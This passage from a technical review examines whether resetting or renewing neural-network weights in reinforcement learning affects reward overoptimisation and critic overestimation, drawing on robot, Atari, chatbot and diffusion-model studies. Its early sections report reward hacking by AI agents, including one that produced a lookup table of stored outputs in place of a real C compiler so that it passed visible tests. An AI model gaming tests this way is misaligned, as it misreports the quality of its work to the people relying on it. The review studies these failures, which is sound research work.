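σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds for every policy that learns from those comparisons. Collecting ten times as many raises the KL budget worth spending by only about 2.3. In experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. If it also holds for ordinary chatbots, restored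 plasticity could help a policy reach the limit sooner but couldn't raise it.

### Stronger models with smaller gaps

The evidence from coding agents seems to reverse the original argument. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. A second set of tests, which they never saw, combined the same features in realistic ways. The measure of exploitation was

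gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller, but no model had a gap of zero. The gaps were also wider on larger tasks, with the 90th-percentile gap rising by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

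Much of this gap comes from incompetence. On one task the agents wrote databases that could join tables and group rows separately but failed when a single query did both. Zhao and colleagues count such failures as reward hacking, although they acknowledge that these aren't deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare. In the most striking exploit, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table for its higher visible score. Weaker models are more likely to leave a gap by accident, so the gap could shrink as models improve even if deliberate exploitation increases.

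Task difficulty may also explain part of the trend. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that, in text-based games with planted loopholes, most models cheated more often as the task got harder. A fixed set of tasks is easier for a stronger model, so it has less to gain from cheating. If the tasks got harder as fast as the models improved, stronger models might no longer cheat less often than weaker ones.

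Models also differ in how developers trained them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two models with the same architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training was mostly supervised fine-tuning, exploited loopholes in 0.4% to 0.8% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, did so in 12% to 16%. Comparing models from different developers mixes differences in training with differences in ability, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer a general effect of scale from hacking rates across models.

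SpecBench has no direct bearing on plasticity, because the agents Zhao and colleagues tested revised their programs over many attempts while their weights stayed fixed. Capability is what a model can do with its current weights, whereas plasticity is how it responds to further training. One can rise while the other falls, as happened in some of the models that Han and colleagues pretrained with stronger weight decay. A proper test would change a model's plasticity without changing its ability. Plasticity injection comes close to that, and experiments that reset neurons in a critic at least change the network that is learning.

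### A model with two learning speeds

A small calculation shows why faster learning could leave exploitation unchanged, worsen it or reduce it. Suppose that training teaches the chatbot a useful skill, q, and an exploit, e. Both start at zero and approach one, but the exploit develops ten times more slowly:

q = 1 − exp(−t)

e = 1 − exp(−t/10)

proxy reward = q + e

true reward = q − 2e

The proxy reward keeps rising throughout training. The true reward rises at first because the skill develops quickly, then falls as the exploit develops more slowly. The slope of the true reward at training time t is exp(−t) − 0.2 exp(−t/10), which is zero at t = ln(5)/0.9, or about 1.8. The true reward peaks there at about 0.51, falls to 0.32 by t = 4, and eventually approaches −1.

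The table shows what happens when a method changes one or both speeds. Its last column compares the runs at a proxy reward of 1.31, which the unchanged run reaches at t = 4.

| Change to the learning speeds | Peak true reward | True reward at t = 4 | True reward at a proxy reward of 1.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 at t = 1.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Both double | 0.51 at t = 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.32 |
| Only the exploit's doubles | 0.27 at t = 1.1 | −0.12 | 0.13 |
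| Only the skill's doubles | 0.68 at t = 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Both halve | 0.51 at t = 3.6 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Doubling both speeds makes the chatbot's true reward much lower at t = 4, but only because the chatbot is further along the same curve. Engineers who stopped training at the peak would get exactly the same chatbot in half the time. Doubling only the exploit's speed lowers the peak, so no stopping time can give a true reward above 0.27. At t = 4, the true rewards in the two cases are almost the same, at −0.10 and −0.12.

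The peak in true reward depends on how fast the exploit develops relative to the skill. If the exploit develops at least half as fast, the true reward never rises above zero. Nobody has measured this ratio for a chatbot before and after a reset. The model assumes that the exploit develops slowly, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. When the team trained on a fifth of their mathematics problems, the reward on those problems rose faster but did not carry over as well to new ones. They suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. An exploit that works everywhere can be quick to learn even if only a few prompts reveal it.

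The effect of extra learning speed also depends on when it is added. At t = 4 the skill is 98% complete and the exploit only 33%, so almost all the added learning from then on is of the exploit, even if the method doubles both speeds equally. If the skill took longer to learn than the exploit, extra speed late in training would mostly improve the skill.

A full reset would set both q and e to zero. After a reset at t = 4, the true reward climbs back to 0.51 by t = 5.8, compared with 0.12 at that time in a run without a reset. The benefit comes from removing the exploit and stopping the run before it returns, and it would appear even if the reset did nothing for plasticity.

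### Comparing runs fairly

Most experiments compare treated and untreated runs after the same number of steps, which makes a method that only slows learning look safe. In the model, halving both speeds raises the true reward at t = 4 from 0.32 to 0.50. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't improve it at any given KL divergence, so they likened the penalty to early stopping. They caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

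Comparing runs at equal proxy reward removes this illusion, as the last column of the table shows. This requires measuring true reward throughout training, because proxy reward doesn't show when true reward starts to fall. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak checker, the policy's training reward kept rising to the end, but its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Some treated runs may also never reach the proxy reward of the untreated one. In that case, the method has limited learning, and the runs can be compared only at the lower scores that both reached.

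Comparing policies at equal KL divergence shows how much true reward each gained for a given change in its behaviour. This works best between runs of the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They also point out that some changes to a policy raise its KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward. The noise in shrink-and-perturb could easily do this. If noise accounts for much of a policy's KL divergence, the policy has had less optimisation than an untreated policy at the same distance, so it may look less exploitative than it is.

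A policy with a higher KL divergence from the starting policy can even exploit the proxy less than one with a lower divergence. Wahi gives an example with three possible outputs, all with a true reward of zero, where the proxy wrongly gives the second a reward of one. The starting policy chooses each output a third of the time. One new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, so its KL divergence is 0.280 and the gap between its proxy and true reward is 0.15. Another chooses the second output 40% of the time and leaves the first at a third, so its KL divergence is only 0.013 but its gap is 0.40. Comparing methods at equal steps, equal proxy reward or equal KL divergence can each mislead, so a claim that a method reduces exploitation is much more convincing if it holds in all three comparisons.

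Another safeguard is a baseline trained without the loophole. *Steering RL Training* ran the same training with the test function protected. The resulting models cheated about 0% of the time in later tests, compared with 79% for models trained with the loophole. But the untrained model also cheated about 0% of the time, so a low cheating rate alone could mean that a method had prevented all learning. The paper therefore required each method to match the protected baseline on both coding performance and cheating.

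They also repeated each experiment three times, which matters when exploits appear suddenly. One method, a penalty triggered by a monitor that was right 90% of the time, had an average hacking rate of 15%, but the exploit emerged during training in only one of its three runs.

The same design could test the effect of plasticity. Engineers could train the chatbot with and without a method such as plasticity injection, once on a reward with a known loophole and once with the loophole closed. The results would show how much the method speeds up useful learning when the loophole is closed and how much it speeds up the exploit when the loophole is open. Together, these measurements would give a rough estimate of the ratio that the toy model's result depends on.

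## Do resets stop a critic from believing false values?

A policy can exploit errors in its critic even when the reward has no loopholes. In many agents, the policy learns to choose the actions the critic rates highest. If the critic overrates an action, the policy will favour it, even though that action correctly receives a low reward. The critic is then trained on targets that include its own inflated prediction, so the error can grow.

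A critic's overestimation of values isn't strictly reward exploitation, because the proxy reward doesn't rise. It is similar, though, with the critic's prediction in place of the proxy reward and the reward the agent actually collects in place of the true reward. Resets can break the loop of overestimation by erasing the inflated predictions, but much gentler changes to the network can also break it.

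### Picking the largest error

A critic that is right on average can still overestimate the action a policy chooses. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic is equally likely to predict 9 or 11 for each. The policy takes the action with the higher prediction. At least one prediction is 11 three times out of four, so the average prediction for the chosen action is 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 9 = 10.5. With 18 actions, as in some Atari games, the average is almost exactly 11.

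Many agents guard against this with clipped double Q-learning, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions. That reduces the initial error but doesn't always stop it from growing.

### One update with numbers

For agents that rate individual actions, the temporal-difference rule becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted future reward from taking action a in state s, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state, s′.

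Suppose the only reward in a game is a coin worth 1, and the critic correctly predicts that grabbing it is worth 1. Once the coin is gone, grabbing again is worth 0, but the critic still predicts 1 because the network's features for the two situations are almost identical. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the target for grabbing the coin is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. With a learning rate of α = 0.5, the prediction moves halfway there, to 1.495. The prediction for grabbing after the coin is gone rises with it, so the next target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.495 = 2.48. After 100 such updates, the prediction is about 40, and it eventually levels off at 100, although the reward was correct every time.

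Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* and derive its limit, r/(1 − γ). In the Atari game *Alien*, the critic's top-rated next action was unusually often the one the agent had just taken. That alone doesn't prove an error, since repeating a move is often right. They also tested the idea by barring the critic from using the same action in its target after a reward. Scores clearly improved in *Alien*, where rewards are frequent, but changed little in three other games.

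The limit holds only if the two predictions rise by the same amount. Otherwise they can grow without bound, which is called value divergence. Suppose the next state's features are twice as large, so its prediction is always double the first. Every reward is zero, and the predictions start at 1 and 2. The target for the first is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so with α = 0.1 the first prediction rises to 1.098, and the second rises to 2.196. Every update multiplies both by 1.098, so after 100 updates the first prediction is about 11,500, although the true value is zero.

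### Many updates on little data

New experience normally corrects such errors. If the agent grabs at the empty square and gets nothing, training on that result lowers the prediction. The correction comes late, however, if the network makes many updates between new experiences. The number of updates per environment step is called the replay ratio. Engineers raise it to learn more from scarce data, but beyond some point performance usually falls.

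Nikishin and colleagues attributed that fall to primacy bias and tested an extreme case. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control. They updated the networks 100,000 times on the first 100 data points, then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps.

Periodic resets helped in more realistic conditions. On a set of robot-control tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, resets raised SAC's interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, from 501 to 656. They raised the same measure for DrQ, an agent that learns from images, from 569 to 762. Each figure uses the best settings found for that method, so the comparison doesn't depend on a replay ratio that suits only one method. The benefit grew with the replay ratio, and at 32 updates per step, resets more than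 doubled SAC's performance.

The study also reports a run on a task called *walker-stand* in which the critic severely overestimated the value of the agent's actions, despite the use of two critics. The predictions had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps, and the agent scored almost nothing. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy. Resets also fixed the opposite problem in a task with rare rewards, where an agent reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but learned nothing from them until its critic was reset.

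In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues used full or partial resets to train agents with about ten times as many updates as usual. Their version of SAC makes 32 updates per step and resets every weight, according to *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), which uses it as a baseline. D'Oro and colleagues reset more often at higher replay ratios, on the theory that each update reduces the network's ability to learn. The nnabla-rl library implements this by counting updates, with a default reset interval of 2.56 million updates, or 80,000 steps at 32 updates per step.

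Klein and colleagues doubt that a high replay ratio is the main cause of plasticity loss. They point to SAC's exploding gradients on a simulated dog, which suggest that training can fail abruptly rather than through gradual decline.

### Preventing divergence without resets

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the extreme experiment and looked at the critic's predictions. They collected 1,000 samples on an easier task, spinning an object with a robotic finger, and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before resuming normal training. Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step and γ was 0.99, so the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. With enough updates, the predictions grew far beyond 100, even for states and actions in the training data.

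Overfitting doesn't easily explain that, because an overfitted critic would predict the right values for data it had trained on and the wrong values elsewhere. Hussing and colleagues also found that their agents could recover without a reset, but took longer after more updates. These agents had an easier task and started with ten times as much data, so this doesn't show that Nikishin and colleagues' agent would eventually have recovered.

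They suspected that the policy was choosing actions absent from the data, where nothing corrected the critic's errors, and that the optimiser's momentum then amplified the resulting large updates. To test the first part, they added a penalty during the initial updates that kept the policy close to actions in the buffer. The predictions still diverged, but much less. This is the most direct evidence here that a policy's search for overrated actions drives the false values. Taking the lower prediction of two critics had not prevented the divergence.

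Their remedy was to divide the features from the critic's last hidden layer by their overall length:

f(x) = x / ‖x‖

The critic's prediction is the dot product of these features, x, and the last layer's weights, w, so its size can't exceed ‖x‖ × ‖w‖. If the features are (300, 400), their length is 500, and with ‖w‖ = 50 the prediction could reach 25,000. Dividing the features by their length gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so the prediction can't exceed 50. The last layer's weights can still grow and raise this limit, but an unfamiliar action can no longer produce an enormous prediction through its features alone.

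With this normalisation, an agent that had made 100,000 early updates began learning as soon as normal training resumed, and its predictions had a sensible scale. Across 15 control tasks, the normalised agent with 8 updates per step matched the mean and interquartile mean scores of an ordinary agent with resets and 32 updates per step. On four tasks with a simulated dog, an agent with only resets did no better than a random policy, while an agent with only normalisation learned well with one update per step. Resets erase false values, but they do little good if those values return before the agent has learned anything useful.

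Resets still helped the normalised agent. It did slightly worse at 32 updates per step than at 8, and resetting only its policy recovered much of the loss. Resetting both networks gave the best mean score. On one hopping task, ordinary SAC with resets beat the normalised agent, apparently because taking the lower of two predictions had made the critic too pessimistic. A normalised agent with a single critic beat SAC with resets on that task, but using one critic made training unstable on some other tasks.

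### Comparing the remedies

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested resets against remedies designed for other problems. They chose three methods for correcting the critic's estimates, three general network regularisers and three treatments for plasticity loss. Using at most one from each group gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. They tested these on 14 robot tasks at 2 and 16 updates per step, with ten runs of each.

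They measured overestimation directly, as the critic's prediction minus the average result of five actual attempts from the same point. They inferred plasticity from signs such as dormant neurons, feature rank and gradient size.

Resets reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. So did two other general methods, layer normalisation and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input. Resets were also the most reliable way to improve scores at the high replay ratio. Adding a correction to the critic's estimates often hurt agents that already used one of the general methods. Clipped double Q-learning helped on some walking and running tasks but did considerable harm on tasks where a robot arm handled objects.

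Overestimation correlated most strongly with poor scores on most tasks, but on the dog tasks the size of the critic's gradients was a better predictor. Nauman and colleagues suggest that correct values matter only once a network can learn. In their experiments, resets also reduced overestimation, so a better score after a reset is weak evidence of restored plasticity.

### Training without a replay buffer

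Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns only from data its current policy has just collected. As in the chatbot example, the critic serves only as a baseline for judging outcomes, and the policy doesn't search for the action the critic rates highest. If the critic overrates a state, every action taken there looks worse than expected, so an overrated action is less likely to start the loop.

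Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still found a clear decline in continual reinforcement learning, where the agent's environment keeps changing. The agent collected blue jewels worth +1 and avoided red ones worth −1 in 100 small mazes. After each of ten rounds, they scrambled the agent's view, replaced the mazes or added new ones. When they scrambled the view or replaced the mazes, an agent that kept its weights did worse than one that started each round from scratch, even though the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones.

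When new mazes were added to the old ones, the experienced agent learned the training mazes well but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Resetting only the last layer did not solve the problem in any condition. Regenerative regularisation and a continuous form of shrink-and-perturb worked much better, especially with layer normalisation. Both also raised scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the agent keeps finding new rooms as it explores.

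Plasticity injection did worse than no treatment in all three conditions. That makes it a riskier tool for studying chatbots, whose training resembles PPO more than SAC. However, Juliani and Ash applied it only to the final layer, so it couldn't renew the earlier layers.

The PPO study measured plasticity through the agents' performance over successive rounds and did not report overestimation. Inflated values may have contributed, but they are a less likely explanation for PPO than for SAC because of how PPO uses its critic.

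### Restored plasticity or erased values?

The answer depends on the algorithm and the task. For agents like SAC trained with many updates per step, inflated values probably explain much of the damage that resets repair. Normalising the critic's features to control their size provides much of the same benefit as resets, which suggests that lost plasticity isn't the whole problem. This evidence isn't conclusive, because normalisation can also help a network keep learning.

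Erasing false value predictions cannot explain the gains from resetting only the policy, because a policy contains no such predictions. Its network may have become hard to train, or it may have been stuck in behavior learned from an earlier, faulty critic. Plasticity injection provides cleaner evidence that the ability to learn matters, because it initially leaves all predictions unchanged, even inflated ones. Juliani and Ash note that plasticity injection had improved off-policy agents on Atari games.

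False values can also damage a critic's plasticity, and a critic that has lost plasticity will be slow to correct them. In Hussing and colleagues' experiment, some predictions fell abruptly after diverging, and the effective rank of the critic's features fell with them. Some networks recovered when new data arrived, but others remained stuck.

A simple experiment could help show whether an agent is stuck because its critic's values are inflated or because of problems in the critic's hidden layers or ranking of actions. Engineers could take a critic whose predictions average 10,000 when the actual rewards average 100, and multiply its last layer's weights and bias by 0.01. That would remove the average inflation but leave the hidden layers and the ranking unchanged. If the agent then learned as well as it does after a full reset, inflated values would be the more likely cause. If it remained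 stuck, the cause would be the hidden layers or the ranking.

### Networks that need fewer resets

The case for routine resets is weaker with newer networks. *SimBa* (2024) introduced an architecture with normalisation and residual connections. Its performance kept improving as the replay ratio rose from 2 to 16, even without resets, though adding resets improved it further.

In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the remaining benefit of resets in some large networks. Before training, they deleted a fixed share of the weights at random and never restored them. In networks with about 109 million parameters before deletion, this raised scores by as much as 40% on hard tasks. The ordinary large networks developed dormant neurons and shrinking gradients in their critics, and resets helped them considerably. The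 sparse networks showed little of either problem, and resets didn't help them and may have slightly harmed them. Small networks did worse when too many weights were deleted.

Ma and colleagues treat the lack of benefit from resets as a sign that the sparse networks had kept their plasticity. The dormant-neuron and gradient measurements support that interpretation, but the reset test alone can't establish it, because a network whose values never became inflated would also gain little from a reset.

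Chen and colleagues reset more selectively, resetting a layer only when its largest weight becomes too large compared with the 99th percentile of weights in that layer. This ratio rose faster at higher replay ratios. The resets clearly helped in *Alien* but made only a modest difference in three other games, and the team warns that resets can destroy useful structure. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) argues that agents overfit partly because they keep replaying their earliest experiences. Resetting the network while keeping the replay buffer does not remove that source of bias.

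### The drop after each reset

A full reset makes the agent temporarily incompetent. If it needs 5,000 steps to recover, resetting every 200,000 steps leaves it impaired for 2.5% of its training. Resetting every 80,000 steps raises that to about 6%. This matters little in a simulator, but a physical robot could fall or hit someone during those steps.

A good average can also include tasks where resets fail completely. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) found that performance collapsed after ordinary resets on several control and navigation tasks. On a maze with four rooms, neither the untreated agent nor the one with ordinary resets learned to reach the goal. The paper's alternative, a group of agents, solved the maze and avoided the collapses elsewhere. A group can keep acting competently while one member relearns, but the older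 members may keep their false values.

Nikishin and colleagues suggest two other remedies. The agent could train on its buffer for a while after a reset before acting again, or it could mix the new policy's actions with those of the old one. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) notes that training after a reset is close to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from an existing dataset. Without new experience, nothing corrects a fresh critic that overrates an untried action, so the first remedy could start the loop again if the retraining is long.

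For a chatbot still in training, a drop in performance after a reset usually wastes computation without harming anyone. The drop matters more for an agent that keeps learning while people use it. Engineers could retrain a copy and deploy it only after testing, but they would lose some of the speed that makes continual learning attractive.

### If the reward itself is wrong

None of these experiments deliberately gave an agent a wrong reward. The reward defined the task, so a higher score always counted as an improvement. Juliani and Ash changed the mazes and the agent's view of them, but never the reward for collecting a jewel. Their results show that some treatments preserve an agent's ability to learn in a changing environment, but not whether the agent would use that ability to exploit a flawed reward.

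The results carry over only to part of the problem. For any action, with all quantities on the same scale,

critic's prediction − true reward = (prediction − proxy reward) + (proxy reward − true reward)

where the rewards are the totals that would follow the action. Suppose the chatbot's reward model gives a padded answer 8, its true quality is 5, and an inflated critic predicts 12. The prediction is too high by 7, of which 4 comes from the critic and 3 from the reward model. A reset followed by successful retraining can remove the 4. The new critic will still learn to predict 8.

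Removing the critic's errors could increase exploitation. A policy that follows its critic's errors is bad at earning the proxy reward, so it may miss flaws in the reward model that a better-trained policy would find. Chatbots trained without a critic, such as those trained with GRPO, have no critic errors for resets to fix.

Juliani and Ash's mazes could provide a direct test. Engineers could deliberately introduce an error by rewarding some red jewels, then count how many jewels of each colour the agent collected with and without regenerative regularisation. If the agent collected more of both colours with regularisation, it would have become better at following the reward, including the part that was wrong.

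## What happens when neurons are reset in a critic trained on an imperfect reward?

The robot and game experiments used a correct reward. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on a reward with known flaws and compared periodic resets of different neurons in its critic. Resetting the dormant neurons, a common way to restore plasticity, made overoptimisation worse. Resetting the active ones reduced it, even though the share of dormant neurons rose.

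This is the most direct test of the question so far, and at face value its result counts against restoring plasticity. But the team measured plasticity only by counting dormant neurons, and their explanation for the result has serious problems.

### An image generator trained on one score

The generator was Stable Diffusion v1.4, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture by removing some of the noise at each of 50 steps. In reinforcement learning terms, the denoising network is the policy and each step is an action. The only reward comes when a reward model scores the finished picture. To save memory, the team froze the original network and trained only small added layers, a common technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

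The reset experiments used Aesthetic Score, a network's estimate of how attractive a picture looks, as the proxy reward and the names of 45 animals as prompts. Exploitation is easy to see in this setting. DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method, produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". AlignProp, which passes the reward model's gradient back through the generator, converged to a single painting style.

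The team couldn't compute the true reward, so they judged the pictures with reward models that weren't used in training, a test they call cross-reward generalisation. They plot another model's score, such as ImageReward, against Aesthetic Score as training proceeds, which lets them compare methods at equal proxy reward. If Aesthetic Score rises from 6 to 7 while ImageReward falls, the generator is probably exploiting a flaw in Aesthetic Score.

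### What the critic does

Reward models learn from finished pictures, so they can't reliably score one that is still half noise. Zhang and colleagues' method, Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization (TDPO), trains a critic to predict the final score from each unfinished picture. The policy's reward at step t is then

T(x_t) = R(x₀) − V(x_t)

where R(x₀) is the proxy reward for the finished picture and V(x_t) is the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 6.5 and the picture ends up scoring 7, the reward is 0.5 and the policy becomes more likely to repeat the step it took. As in PPO, the critic serves only as a baseline.

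The critic is small, with 1,232 hidden neurons. It borrows the reward model's encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and adds five layers with 1,024, 128, 64, 16 and 1 units. Its quality still affects how well the generator learns. When the team trained the generator on a different reward, HPSv2, but gave the critic the encoder from Aesthetic Score, the generator became much worse at raising its HPSv2 reward.

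### Four reset conditions

TDPO-R, the version with resets, resets the critic's active neurons every 10 epochs, which is every 2,560 pictures and 1,000 gradient updates. It classifies neurons by the activation score from Sokar and colleagues, which compares a neuron's average activation with its layer's. The threshold is zero, so a neuron counts as dormant only if it outputs zero for every picture in the sample, and even one that hardly ever fires counts as active. A reset draws new random values for a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

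| Neurons reset in the critic | What the critic keeps | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Baseline |
| Dormant | Its active neurons | Worst of the four |
| All | Only the borrowed encoder | Worse than the baseline |
| Active | Its dormant neurons | Better than the baseline |

Without resets, the share of dormant neurons rose slowly during training. Resetting the dormant neurons kept it lower throughout, while resetting the active ones raised it considerably.

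Active resets also beat a KL penalty on cross-reward generalisation. That comparison is hard to interpret because a penalty's effect depends heavily on its weight, which the listed settings don't include.

The same resets did not help in the policy. Its LoRA layers had almost no dormant neurons at a threshold of zero. Raising the threshold to 0.1 identified more, but resetting them made no clear difference. Resetting the active neurons made it hard for the policy to raise even the proxy reward. The team attributes this to forgetting, since the resets affected nearly all the trainable weights, and suggests that a replay buffer might help. The original Stable Diffusion weights stayed frozen, so the resets could only erase or scramble what fine-tuning had added.

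### Did the helpful reset restore plasticity?

Resetting neurons did the opposite, by the study's only measure of plasticity. Sokar and colleagues give some reason to take that measure seriously. They trained a network with many dormant neurons, taken from an Atari agent, to imitate a better agent. The network got worse as training went on, while a freshly initialised one kept improving.

But the rise in dormant neurons may be a side effect of how the active resets work. A neuron with new random weights has some chance of outputting zero for every picture, especially when all the pictures show animals and share similar features. An active reset redraws every live neuron and leaves the dead ones alone, so the number of dead neurons can grow. If 5% of the redrawn neurons turn out dead each time, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, are still alive after ten resets. Resetting dormant neurons instead gives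 each dead neuron another chance to come alive. This argument is strongest for the first layer, which contains 83% of the hidden neurons.

The neurons that stay alive after an active reset have fresh weights, so they may learn new targets faster than they could before. Liu and colleagues, who proposed using gradients to choose which neurons to reset, argue that a neuron's ability to keep learning matters more than how active it is. A critic could therefore gain plasticity even as a larger share of its neurons becomes dormant. Zhang and colleagues didn't train their critics on new targets, so nobody knows whether this happened.

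Fewer dormant neurons didn't mean better results in other experiments either. *Reward Inflation* (2026) made the rewards of a simulated running robot grow or shrink over time, at rates from −5% to 10%. The 10% rate left the fewest dormant neurons and gave the worst performance. In *DrM* (2023), a method that also reset non-dormant neurons clearly beat ReDo, which resets only dormant ones, on three robot tasks. The team suspects that the wider resets helped the robot explore. Both studies treated the reward as correct, so neither tested exploitation. But their results make it risky to use the share of dormant neurons as a measure of plasticity, as *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) does for a language model that writes prompts.

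### Can dead neurons act as a regulariser?

Zhang and colleagues think dormant neurons regularise the critic by stopping it from fitting an imperfect reward too closely. On this view, resetting the active neurons removes the primacy bias they carry, but resetting the dormant ones removes the regularisation. The team also found that once a neuron in the critic went dormant, it stayed dormant for the rest of training, which they take as a sign of lasting regularisation.

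A neuron staying dormant is weak evidence that its dormancy is useful. The critic uses ReLU neurons, which get no gradient if they output zero for every picture, so a dormant neuron would probably stay dormant whether or not that helped. Sokar and colleagues found that dormancy became increasingly persistent in Atari agents and interpreted it as wasted capacity.

A dead neuron also adds nothing to the critic's prediction, so it can limit the critic only by leaving it with fewer working neurons. If that is how the protection works, a critic built with fewer neurons should do just as well, and deleting the dead neurons should make no difference. The team doesn't report testing either prediction. It also isn't clear why a smaller critic would help, since the reward model would have the same flaws.

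A simpler possible explanation for the harm from resetting dormant neurons is that the resets added noise to the critic. Zhang and colleagues gave each reset neuron random outgoing weights, so it immediately sent a random signal into a trained critic. ReDo instead sets these weights to zero. When Sokar and colleagues tried random outgoing weights in their Atari agents, scores were similar or worse. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment with outgoing weights of zero would show whether the noise caused the harm.

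Active resets reduced overoptimisation and full resets increased it, which is even harder to explain because both leave the critic almost blank. In a network like this critic, the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next. If 900 of the 1,024 neurons in the first layer are active, an active reset also redraws 900 of the 1,024 incoming weights of every neuron in the second layer, including the dormant ones. An active reset mainly preserves the dormant neurons in the first layer. Either keeping them dormant matters a great deal, or the difference between the two resets is partly chance.

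Another experiment in the study fits the regulariser theory badly. It replaced the critic's ReLU neurons with leaky ReLU ones, which pass on a small fraction of each negative signal. A leaky neuron almost never outputs exactly zero, so with a threshold of zero nearly all of them count as active, and resetting the active neurons means resetting nearly all of them. If dormant neurons protect against overoptimisation, this version should have done worse than ordinary TDPO-R, but it did better when evaluated with PickScore. That is only one comparison, and leaky neurons may have improved the critic in another way, but the critic evidently didn't need dormant neurons to do well.

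### A rival explanation: the size of the policy's updates

Resets may also affect overoptimisation by changing the policy's updates, though this is a hypothesis rather than a finding of the study. The critic's prediction is subtracted from the proxy reward, so a reset that changes the prediction also changes what the policy learns from each picture.

Suppose two pictures score 7.2 and 6.8, and a trained critic predicts 7 for both. The policy is trained on the score minus the prediction, which is +0.2 for the first picture and −0.2 for the second, so it makes the first more likely and the second less likely. A newly reset critic might predict about 0 for both. The differences would then be about 7.2 and 6.8, roughly 35 times as large, and the policy would make both pictures more likely.

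Averaged over every step the policy might take, the change cancels out. The prediction depends on the unfinished picture x and not on the step a that the policy takes next, so its contribution to the average update is

V(x) Σ π(a|x) ∇log π(a|x) = V(x) ∇Σ π(a|x) = V(x) ∇1 = 0

where π(a|x) is the probability of taking step a. But training uses a limited number of pictures, so some of the change remains as noise, and the team also capped the length of each gradient at 1.

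The cap can make the noise crowd out the useful signal. Suppose the two pictures push the weights in perpendicular directions, g₁ and g₂, each of length 1. With the trained critic, the combined gradient is 0.2g₁ − 0.2g₂, which has a length of 0.28. With the blank critic it is

7.2g₁ + 6.8g₂ = 7(g₁ + g₂) + 0.2(g₁ − g₂)

which has a length of 9.9. The useful part, 0.2(g₁ − g₂), is the same as before, but the cap divides the whole gradient by 9.9, so the useful part shrinks to a tenth of its size. A larger batch would cancel more of the noise. Until the critic recovers, the policy may learn less from the proxy reward and drift more at random.

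The critic might not recover before its next reset. The team set the critic's clipping range to 0.2. In PPO, a similar limit discourages each prediction from moving more than that distance from its old value before the algorithm collects new data. If the limit works the same way here, a critic that restarts at 0 would reach only about 2 after ten epochs, when the next reset sends it back to 0.

All this depends on the scale of the rewards. The formulas in the original TDPO study use the raw score, but its training procedure is based on DDPO's code. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same first author, reports that its baselines, including DDPO, normalise rewards separately for each prompt. If TDPO does the same, its rewards average about zero, and a blank critic that predicts zero does little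 harm.

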